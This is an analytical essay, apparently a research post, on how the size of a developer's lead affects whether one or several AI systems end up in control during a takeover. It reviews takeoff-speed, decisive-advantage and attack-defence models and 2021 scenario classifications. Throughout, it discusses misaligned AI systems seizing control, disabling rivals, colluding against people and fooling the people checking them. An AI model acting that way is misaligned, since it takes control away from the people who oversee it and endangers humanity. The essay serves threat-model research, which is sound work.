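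If the failures are fully correlated, the four systems are either all aligned or all misaligned. A misaligned system then never faces an aligned one of equal strength, and the only remaining protection is that the misaligned systems might obstruct each other.

The comparison changes if alignment is very hard. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of producing a misaligned system. A lone leader then has a 20% chance of producing an aligned one, while four independent developers have a 59% chance of producing at least one. This is a reason to want developers to try different safety methods, even in a dangerously close race. But one aligned system among three misaligned ones might not be enough to prevent a takeover.

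Developers of similar strength can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests that both companies see some value in this. A leader far ahead could invite outside testers too, but the testers' own AI systems would be much weaker than the leader's.

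## How lead size affects whether one system or many end up in control

With a large enough lead, one developer or its AI system could take control before anyone could stop it. Nobody knows how large that lead must be, because no country or company has ever controlled the whole world. Researchers have estimated the required lead from the history of earlier technologies, from economic growth and from models of conflict between AI systems.

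### Takeoff time and the usual lag

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the usual lag between rival AI projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond the combined intelligence of humanity. If the takeoff is much shorter than the lag, the leader finishes it before any rival starts. If it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is ever overwhelmingly ahead.

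To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies. The slower superpower was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, 4 with satellites and intercontinental missiles, and 1 with human spaceflight. Bostrom therefore expected a single winner from a takeoff that lasts days or weeks and several survivors from one that lasts decades. He thought either outcome was quite possible if the takeoff lasts months or a few years.

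One project can win even if two are in takeoff at the same time. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the leader. An AI needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become superintelligent. The leader's AI becomes superintelligent in month 12, but the follower's AI doesn't do most of the work of improving itself until month 15.

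Copying helps the follower, but a follower that is too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances. A project run by AI would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and did not take over the world. One reader suggested that it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities, in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Even a four-year lead in atomic weapons may therefore not have been decisive.

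### Thirty years at industrial speed

Kokotajlo estimated the necessary lead in 2019. He claimed that since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country had several times been able to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, as Paul Christiano expected, the equivalent lead would be between just under four months and 3 years. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would get that far ahead.

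China's average lag of seven months is within this range, and the two-month gap between OpenAI and Google in May 2026 is below it. But the range applies only once technology in general is advancing 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the industrial era, which isn't happening yet.

The historical claim is also shaky. One reader objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel, because the industry of the time could not supply it. The reader added that the United States was roughly 30 years ahead of its opponents in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo later called the model "a bit janky" in the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had guessed the range of 0.3 to 3 years and had no data showing that the necessary lead has shrunk as technology has sped up.

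### Whether copying speeds up too

Faster technological progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable, but may also make it harder to get. Martin, who wrote *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* with Clarke, described two extremes in a 2021 comment. If AI makes technological progress 100 times faster and nothing else changes, a one-year lead equals 100 years of progress at today's rate. If everything speeds up equally, including the spread of ideas, a one-year lead will be as hard to get as a 100-year lead is today. Martin expected an outcome between these extremes, with the spread of ideas speeding up less than research. A faster takeoff would then make a single winner more likely, but by a very uncertain amount.

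A formula covers both extremes. Suppose the usual lag is *L* years, technology becomes *s* times faster and copying becomes *d* times faster. The lag shrinks to *L*/*d*, but each year of it contains *s* years of ordinary progress, so

lead in ordinary years = *L* × *s*/*d*.

If a decisive advantage takes 30 ordinary years, as Kokotajlo guessed, *s*/*d* has to be at least 30/*L*.

| Usual lag | How many times more technology must speed up than copying |
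|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 |
| 7 months (China's average) | 51 |
| 2 months (Google in May 2026) | 180 |

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of up to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping distillation. A two-month lag would fall short even if technology advanced 100 times faster and copying didn't speed up at all, because it would then equal about 17 years of progress at today's pace.

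Copying could even slow down once AI systems have replaced the human researchers. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that no person will then know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe and no place for a human spy. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely let even a small nation outgrow everyone else, and a head start of months might, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. One reply was that rapid improvement in AI software might end long before the world had built all the new factories, which would give other countries time to catch up in AI while most of the economic growth was still to come.

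### How much of the world a leader needs

Martin also noted that estimates of how strong a project has to be differ greatly depending on whether they are based on economics or history. In economic terms, it needs a large share of something like world output or AI computing power. Reading-group participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought the most realistic route was an abrupt change in the relative value of resources. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then have 90%.

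People in history have started with much less. Martin's example is Hitler, who in 1920 had a tiny share of any resource and 20 years later had the power to cause the deaths of more than ten million people. Members of the reading group discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Many local allies joined them, and European diseases killed many of their opponents. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could use allies in the same way, for instance by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge.

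These cases are weak evidence about decisive advantage, partly because Hitler never had one and lost, and partly because people remember the few small groups that won and forget the many that failed. The economic approach at least gives an upper limit on the share needed, since an AI with more than half of world output could probably win by military force alone, according to one reader of Kokotajlo's review. Kokotajlo guessed that a company would need much less, perhaps 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

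### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might get past half of world output without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes economies grow faster the larger they are. If output starts at *Y*₀ and the growth rate is proportional to output, then after *t* years

output = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* sets the speed. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows at 10% a year, while the other has 40% and grows at 6.7%. After nine years the larger bloc has grown tenfold and is six times the size of the smaller one. After 9.9 years it has grown a hundredfold and is 51 times the size. The smaller bloc is five years behind the whole time.

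A larger bloc outgrows a smaller one only if the two don't trade or share technology. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with each other. Forethought still finds it plausible that an American lead in AI could push the share above half, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

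Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and the new machines would be built there too. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the country richer.

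RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions. In some simulations, copying and the time needed to build new capacity eroded the lead. In others, even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. This can happen without self-improving AI, because a leader learns from customer data and invests its profits in more infrastructure. The initial size of the lead therefore doesn't determine the outcome. An article on the simulations, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that a country might win this way without having the best models.

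### Coalitions, states and companies

The followers could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder in AI than in trade, because progress in AI depends more on a small number of talented people who talk to each other. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that could itself gain a decisive advantage. But control by a coalition of many governments would be a very different outcome from control by a single company.

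Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He didn't think a company could pull ahead in this way, because it would need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined. A company that kept its technology to itself would also earn less than competitors that sold theirs, and fall behind. But companies can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

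Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery rather than by fighting it, probably after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company. In that case, the lead that matters is the country's lead over other countries, plus whatever advantage the company needs at home. Forethought considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

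The evidence suggests that a country with a lead of years could plausibly gain a decisive economic and military advantage from superintelligence, but that a company with a lead of a month or two would need more than its lead to do so. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* treats such an advantage as certain, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### When one system disables the others

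Estimates based on countries may not apply to AI systems that attack each other directly. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models such a conflict. In the model, the first powerful system prepares an attack on its rivals, and the second prepares a defence. An attack permanently disables any system that has not finished its defence.

Suppose each system needs a takeoff time *T* before it can prepare anything. The second system starts *L* after the first, an attack takes *A* to prepare and carry out, and a defence takes *D*. The attack comes at *T* + *A*, and the second system's defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, so one system wins if

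*A* < *L* + *D*.

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the first system wins with any lead longer than 27 days. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the first system wins even with no lead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give examples of how to turn guesses about the lag, attack time and defence time into the probability of a single winner. Someone who is fairly sure that the lag will be months, and that attack and defence will each take days, should put that probability at 92% or more. But if the average is 15 days for the lag, 30 days for an attack and 3 days for a defence, with modest uncertainty about each, the probability is only 0.3%. The result depends mostly on how long an attack takes, which nobody knows.

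They lean towards thinking that attack is faster than defence, based on cybersecurity research. An attacker with a small budget needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. A defender with a large budget may find nearly all the flaws, which can reverse the advantage. Advanced AI systems would presumably have large budgets, so the research only weakly supports a single winner. People can also prepare defences before the second system exists, which shortens *D*.

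Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about whether a takeoff that speeds up near the end favours the leader. In their model, the late speed-up makes no difference because it changes none of the three times. They get this result by assuming that an attack either works completely or fails completely, however strong the two systems are. They acknowledge that the result no longer holds if the stronger system is more likely to win, which seems realistic.

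A system that could win might still not attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking has a higher expected value than peace if the chance of success is above (50 − 40)/(100 − 40), or one in six. If other systems would punish a failed attack so severely that the system valued it at 0, the chance would have to be above one in two.

Having more rivals also discourages attacks, since the attacker has to beat all of them. An attacker with a 92% chance of beating each of four rivals would beat all four about 72% of the time, if the outcomes are independent. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself. This uncertainty is likely because developers can't test each other's unreleased models.

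The model assumes that the systems don't bargain, because they can hide their strength and can't guarantee their promises. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the American and Chinese systems make a deal in both endings.

### Whether several systems are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several systems in control than with one. Suppose that a tenth of powerful systems are aligned. If one system ends up in control, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is aligned. If a large number of systems share control, about a tenth of them will be aligned. That minority might be enough to protect people, much as small countries gain influence by joining alliances.

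In this example, sharing control is safer if the aligned tenth can protect people more than 10% of the time, which is not a high threshold. The threshold rises as alignment gets easier. If nine systems in ten were aligned, a single system would be safe 90% of the time, so sharing control would be safer only if it protected people more than 90% of the time.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a single winner would have to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt. Millidge thinks several systems are more likely to end up in control, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and competitors are close together in capability.

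However, the thought experiment depends on a large population, and there may be only a few leading systems. With four independent systems, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Correlated failures would raise that chance to as much as 90%, the same as for a single system.

An aligned minority's share may also shrink. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment could make a system slightly less capable. Even without that handicap, Forethought's equation implies that an aligned tenth growing on its own would fall to about 1% of the total by the time the other nine-tenths, working together, had grown tenfold. Misaligned systems that colluded against people could produce such a split.

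The systems might also fight long wars with each other, which could kill people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single system could be safer. They also concede that having more developers makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous systems, or to detect and disable them. They therefore doubt that adding developers would make people safer overall.

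The case for several systems is good if alignment is unlikely, failures are independent and wars are rare. With about four leading developers that use similar methods, failures are probably not independent, and most of the advantage in the thought experiment disappears. Measures that make any attack harder, such as automatic repair of software flaws, are easier to justify because they also help against a lone misaligned system.

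### Counting developers and counting systems

The number of developers can differ from the number of systems with separate goals, since all copies of a model count as one system. In Veld's scenario, the rival governments that run Agent-4 all depend on a system with the same goals. One company can also have several systems, for example if its older model is aligned and its newer one isn't.

Governments can reduce the number of developers by merging them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that most scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon lean towards centralisation, either because laboratories join a government project or because one system escapes. Merging all the American companies would lengthen the lead over the next independent developer but leave fewer independent attempts at alignment.

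AI systems could further reduce the number of systems in control by bargaining. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two countries each have a misaligned system, and the two systems agree to replace themselves with a single one. Anyone counting developers would have considered that world multipolar until the end.

A coalition of people is less stable than a single system. Bostrom describes 100 conspirators, 60 of whom could seize power and exclude the rest. Then 35 of those 60 could exclude the other 25, and so on. Each conspirator has a reason not to begin, since they could be excluded later. Forethought raises the same worry about blocs of countries that outgrow the others. An AI whose copies all share one goal doesn't have this problem, so it might use an advantage that a human group would not.

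The table gives the most likely outcome for leads of different sizes. History offers some support for the slow column, since none of the Cold War leads of 1 to 60 months gave one country control of the world. The fast column is based only on argument, because nothing like a fast takeoff has happened. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts several months, which puts it between the slow and fast columns.

| Lead | Slow takeoff (many years or decades) | Fast takeoff (weeks or less) |
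|---|---|---|
| Wide (a year or more) | Several in control, unless the leader can prevent copying for years or its lead compounds (some historical support) | One in control, if it chooses to use its advantage (argument alone) |
| Moderate (about six months) | Several in control (some historical support) | Probably one, unless rivals have prepared defences in advance (argument alone) |
| Narrow (one or two months) | Several in control (some historical support) | One if it can finish its takeoff and attack within the lead; otherwise several, which may fight, bargain or merge (argument alone) |

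## Why frameworks from before 2022 left developer lead implicit

Speed and lead together shape how a takeover might end. Clarke and Martin's classification of takeover scenarios, published in two posts in September 2021, used speed as one of its main variables but had no variable for lead. *AI 2027*, published less than four years later, tracks the lead almost month by month.

### Seven scenarios and three variables

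In the first post, Clarke and Martin compared seven scenarios that other people had written. They found that three variables were enough to tell the scenarios apart: speed, polarity (one system in control or several) and alignment. Speed meant whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest.

Frameworks from before 2022 classified alignment failures by how the systems came to have the wrong goals. An *outer-misaligned* system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, but that objective isn't what people want. For example, a police system might learn to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. An *inner-misaligned* system ends up with a goal other than the one it was trained on, such as avoiding shutdown.

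| Scenario | Speed | Systems in control | Misalignment | What stands in for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Speed |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several | Outer | Rapid sharing of a breakthrough |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Several | Outer | Competitive pressure |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Several | Outer | Competitive pressure |
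| Production Web | Slow | Several | Outer | Competitive pressure |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Several | Inner | Competitive pressure |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner | A strong lead, with no length given |

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. The four slow scenarios with several systems differ mainly in how far the systems' goals are from what people want. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the systems' goals are close enough to human goals that Clarke and Martin give perhaps even odds that some people are left alone. In the Production Web, automated companies maximise output and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

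Clarke and Martin listed six other variables: how far the systems act on long-term plans of their own, how general their abilities are, how strong competitive pressures are, what makes the takeover irreversible, how similar the systems are, and whether they cooperate or fight. The first two are the same in all seven scenarios.

### What each scenario assumes about the world

In the second post, published nine days later, Clarke and Martin compared the scenarios on four more characteristics. They did this because slow scenarios need an explanation of why people keep using dangerous systems for years, often after accidents, whereas in a fast scenario nobody has time to react.

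*Crucial decisions* are the specific human mistakes a scenario depends on, such as automating the economy on a large scale. *Competitive pressures* are the incentives to keep using AI despite the danger. *Takeover capabilities* are the abilities AI systems need to take over, and they need fewer if people have already put them in charge of factories and drones. The *hackability* of alignment is how far developers can correct misbehaviour through a series of small fixes.

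Hackability is most dangerous at an intermediate level, where small fixes work only on weaker systems. People gain confidence, hand over more decisions, and find out too late that the fixes have stopped working. If small fixes always work, there is no disaster, and if they never work, repeated accidents may persuade people to slow down.

Clarke and Martin were unsure how strong competitive pressures would be, and offered two historical comparisons, neither of which depends on how far ahead any competitor is. Countries have not used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so offered a temporary advantage, which suggests restraint. But they kept burning fossil fuels for decades after the first climate warnings, which suggests the opposite.

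### The survey of researchers

The first post also drew on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, the survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They assumed that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

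Three of the scenarios were takeovers: one system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the two parts of *What failure looks like*. The others were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for anything else was 20%. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined 50%.

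Individual answers varied widely around these medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or higher. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the organisers advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios overlapped.

The survey's descriptions of the takeover scenarios specified whether one system or several took over, but not who built the systems or how far apart the developers were. A respondent who gave 20% to the *Superintelligence* scenario might have imagined a developer two weeks ahead of its rivals or one five years ahead. The survey therefore provides no evidence about how large a lead researchers expected.

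### The variables that stand in for lead

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, the first system finishes its takeoff before anyone can respond, so the size of the developer's lead doesn't matter as long as it is longer than the takeoff.

Polarity, meaning whether one AI system or several end up in control, reflects part of the effect of a developer's lead. If one system ends up in control, its developer was presumably far enough ahead, but a reader can't infer how many months that was. Several systems may share control because their developers were close together, or because a developer with a long lead sold its technology to everyone.

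A lead affects people's incentives through competitive pressure. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a world where AI systems learn to make everything look good to the people checking them. In the story, the American defence establishment wants the AI boom to go as fast as China's because being "even a few years behind" could make the country irrelevant. Later, many people are frightened and would like to stop, but AI forecasts show what would happen if America stopped and China didn't.

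Both passages are about a lead, or the fear of losing one. Clarke and Martin's second post groups them with profits and benefits to shareholders as "somewhat strong" competitive pressure. That is accurate but loses information, because a company with a two-year lead can still be under strong pressure from its investors, and only the lead shows how long it could resist that pressure before a rival caught up.

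Two scenarios come closer to making the lead explicit. In "soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage", which Clarke and Martin took from Kokotajlo, a government or research group concentrates its efforts and gets a strong lead. Clarke and Martin write that once it has this lead, it no longer matters whether anyone else's AI is aligned, but they don't say how many months or years a strong lead is. The "flash economy" scenario instead requires followers to have a very short catch-up time. Its central breakthrough has to leak or spread quickly, since otherwise one group could keep it and gain a decisive advantage.

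Clarke and Martin even varied the lead once without treating it as a variable. They created new scenarios by changing the four characteristics. In one of these, a system that is not much more capable than its rivals takes over because it is exceptionally good at one thing, such as hacking or manipulation. They reached this scenario by lowering the capability a takeover needs, which also reduced the necessary lead to almost nothing.

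### Lead was already a familiar subject

Some researchers did consider developer leads before 2022. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues made the gap between teams central to their race model, and economists were still using that model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a month before Clarke and Martin's posts. In 2014, Bostrom compared the usual lag between developers with the length of the takeoff. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument concerned how many months or years of lead would be decisive.

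In January 2021, Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* listed ways a leader might extend its lead during a takeoff. The leader could lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, attract more talent and investment, and collect more data as more people used its product.

Clarke and Martin knew about this work. They included Kokotajlo's scenario and linked to his review, and Martin discussed what a one-year lead would be worth in a comment under the first post. The omission was therefore limited to their classification and others like it.

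*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is an earlier example. It breaks such a catastrophe into steps, including one in which a superintelligent AI gains a decisive strategic advantage "over humanity". This step concerns the gap between the AI and people, whereas Kokotajlo's argument was about the gap between one project and the next.

### Reasons for the omission

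The texts support two explanations for leaving lead implicit. First, Clarke and Martin wanted to tell existing scenarios apart, and lead would not have helped. Only one of the seven is slow and ends with a single system, so speed and polarity already identify the scenario with the strong lead. Second, they define takeover by who makes the important decisions at the end, regardless of how they came to make them.

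This explains the first post better than the second. The second post is largely about how the world gets to a takeover, including which decisions people make and why, so a developer's lead would have been relevant. Yet the post mentions a lead only in its entry for soft takeoff.

The other well-supported explanation is that the original stories contained few leads to record. The brain-in-a-box scenario has only one project that matters. At the other extreme, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes the Production Web and the flash economy, treats the leader as interchangeable.

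Critch compares these processes to a group walking to a restaurant. Somebody is always in front, but if that person wanders off, the others keep going. In Critch's Production Web story, researchers publish an algorithm and many competing companies build on it. Critch tells two versions, one in which managers lose their jobs first and one in which engineers do, and both end the same way. Aligning or shutting down one company's system might therefore not be enough to prevent that ending.

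Critch also cites the race described by Armstrong and colleagues as an example of such a process, because any company that keeps its safety standards falls behind. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the distance between the top two teams. So even if Critch is right that replacing the leader changes little, the size of its lead could still matter a lot.

Interest may also have moved elsewhere. In the review, Kokotajlo wrote that he now thought less about decisive advantage and more about points of no return, after which people can no longer avert a bad outcome. He considered a version of part 2 of *What failure looks like*, which involves many AI systems, the most plausible path to disaster, and added that the old discussion of leads might no longer be very relevant.

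Other researchers may have felt the same. Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of their respondents had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field, though possibly only because other scenarios had come to seem more likely. There is direct evidence that Kokotajlo's attention shifted, but the claim that such a shift influenced the classification is an inference.

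Lack of data is another plausible explanation, but it is also an inference, since neither post mentions it. In 2021 outsiders had few large models to compare, no open-weight model was close to the frontier, and there was no shared index of how many months one developer was behind another. A claim that China was six months behind would have had little data to support it. The averages that Epoch AI now publishes go back only to 2023.

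The lack of data probably explains why nobody in 2021 estimated named developers' leads in months, but it is a weaker explanation for why the classification didn't include leads at all. People can reason about leads without measuring them. Bostrom used the dates of bombs and satellites, the race model needs no data, and the leads in *AI 2027* are guesses. Better data also didn't make everyone classify scenarios by lead. Kasirzadeh (2024) classifies them by how the harm unfolds, distinguishing a sudden, decisive catastrophe from one that builds up through many smaller disruptions.

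### What a stated lead would change

By 2025, the size of the lead was explicitly disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one school of thought in which powerful AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and quotes a claim that a lead of "mere months" could be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that whether a system is decisive depends on what AI others have. A country with AI at level 30 on an imaginary capability scale might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals only slightly behind.

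The scenarios of 2021 can be recoded in the same way. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the change from a slightly strange world to one beyond human control takes about three years. Suppose that America and China advance equally fast, and that America becomes militarily irrelevant once it is two years behind. If America stops, China first has to draw level and then get two years ahead, so

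longest pause = America's lead + the time China needs to get too far ahead.

America can stop for two years if the two countries start level, or for three years, the full length of the scenario, if it starts a year ahead.

The difference matters more later on. Suppose that progress has become ten times faster, so that China needs only 2.4 months to make what used to be two years of progress. With no lead, America can now stop for only 2.4 months. With a lead that is still one year, it can stop for more than 14 months. (This assumes that China follows the same path a year behind and doesn't depend on American progress.)

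In Christiano's story, people at this stage still understand the new factories well enough to shut them down while experts work out what is happening. A year might give the experts enough time, but ten weeks almost certainly would not. Even a year might not save anyone, since Christiano deliberately made alignment harder in this story than he expects it to be. But Clarke and Martin's three variables have the same values whether the experts have a year or ten weeks: slow, several systems, outer misaligned.

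In the flash economy scenario, specifying how far ahead one developer is could change whether one AI system takes over or several do. On the first day, a company releases open-source software that can negotiate deals by itself. Within 60 days, dozens of automated organisations are using it, and by day 150 they do business with almost every major company. By the start of the second year, one of these organisations has brokered a deal for all the nuclear powers to disarm, after armed drones visited some of their leaders.

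Now suppose the company keeps its software secret. If rivals need one month to build their own, several systems still develop at the same time. If they need 13 months, the first company's system could disarm the nuclear powers before any competitor exists, leaving one system in control, much as in the brain-in-a-box scenario. But Critch thinks competition makes such rapid expansion more likely, so the first system might expand more slowly on its own.

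Even a lead of days would matter in the later part of this story, when three of the organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five others a day, so the total can grow sixfold daily. An organisation three days ahead would have 6³, or 216, times as many factories. In the story, one of the three does get ahead, by an unstated amount, and they divide the planet between them to avoid a conflict. An organisation with 216 times as many factories as its rivals would have much less reason to share.

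In the brain-in-a-box scenario, the size of the developer's lead would not affect the outcome once the takeoff has begun. If the takeoff lasts three days, a rival one month behind will not have a comparable system by the third day, and neither will a rival five years behind. Clarke and Martin mention that a close race beforehand might have made the developer careless, but that affects how likely the scenario is to begin, not how it ends.
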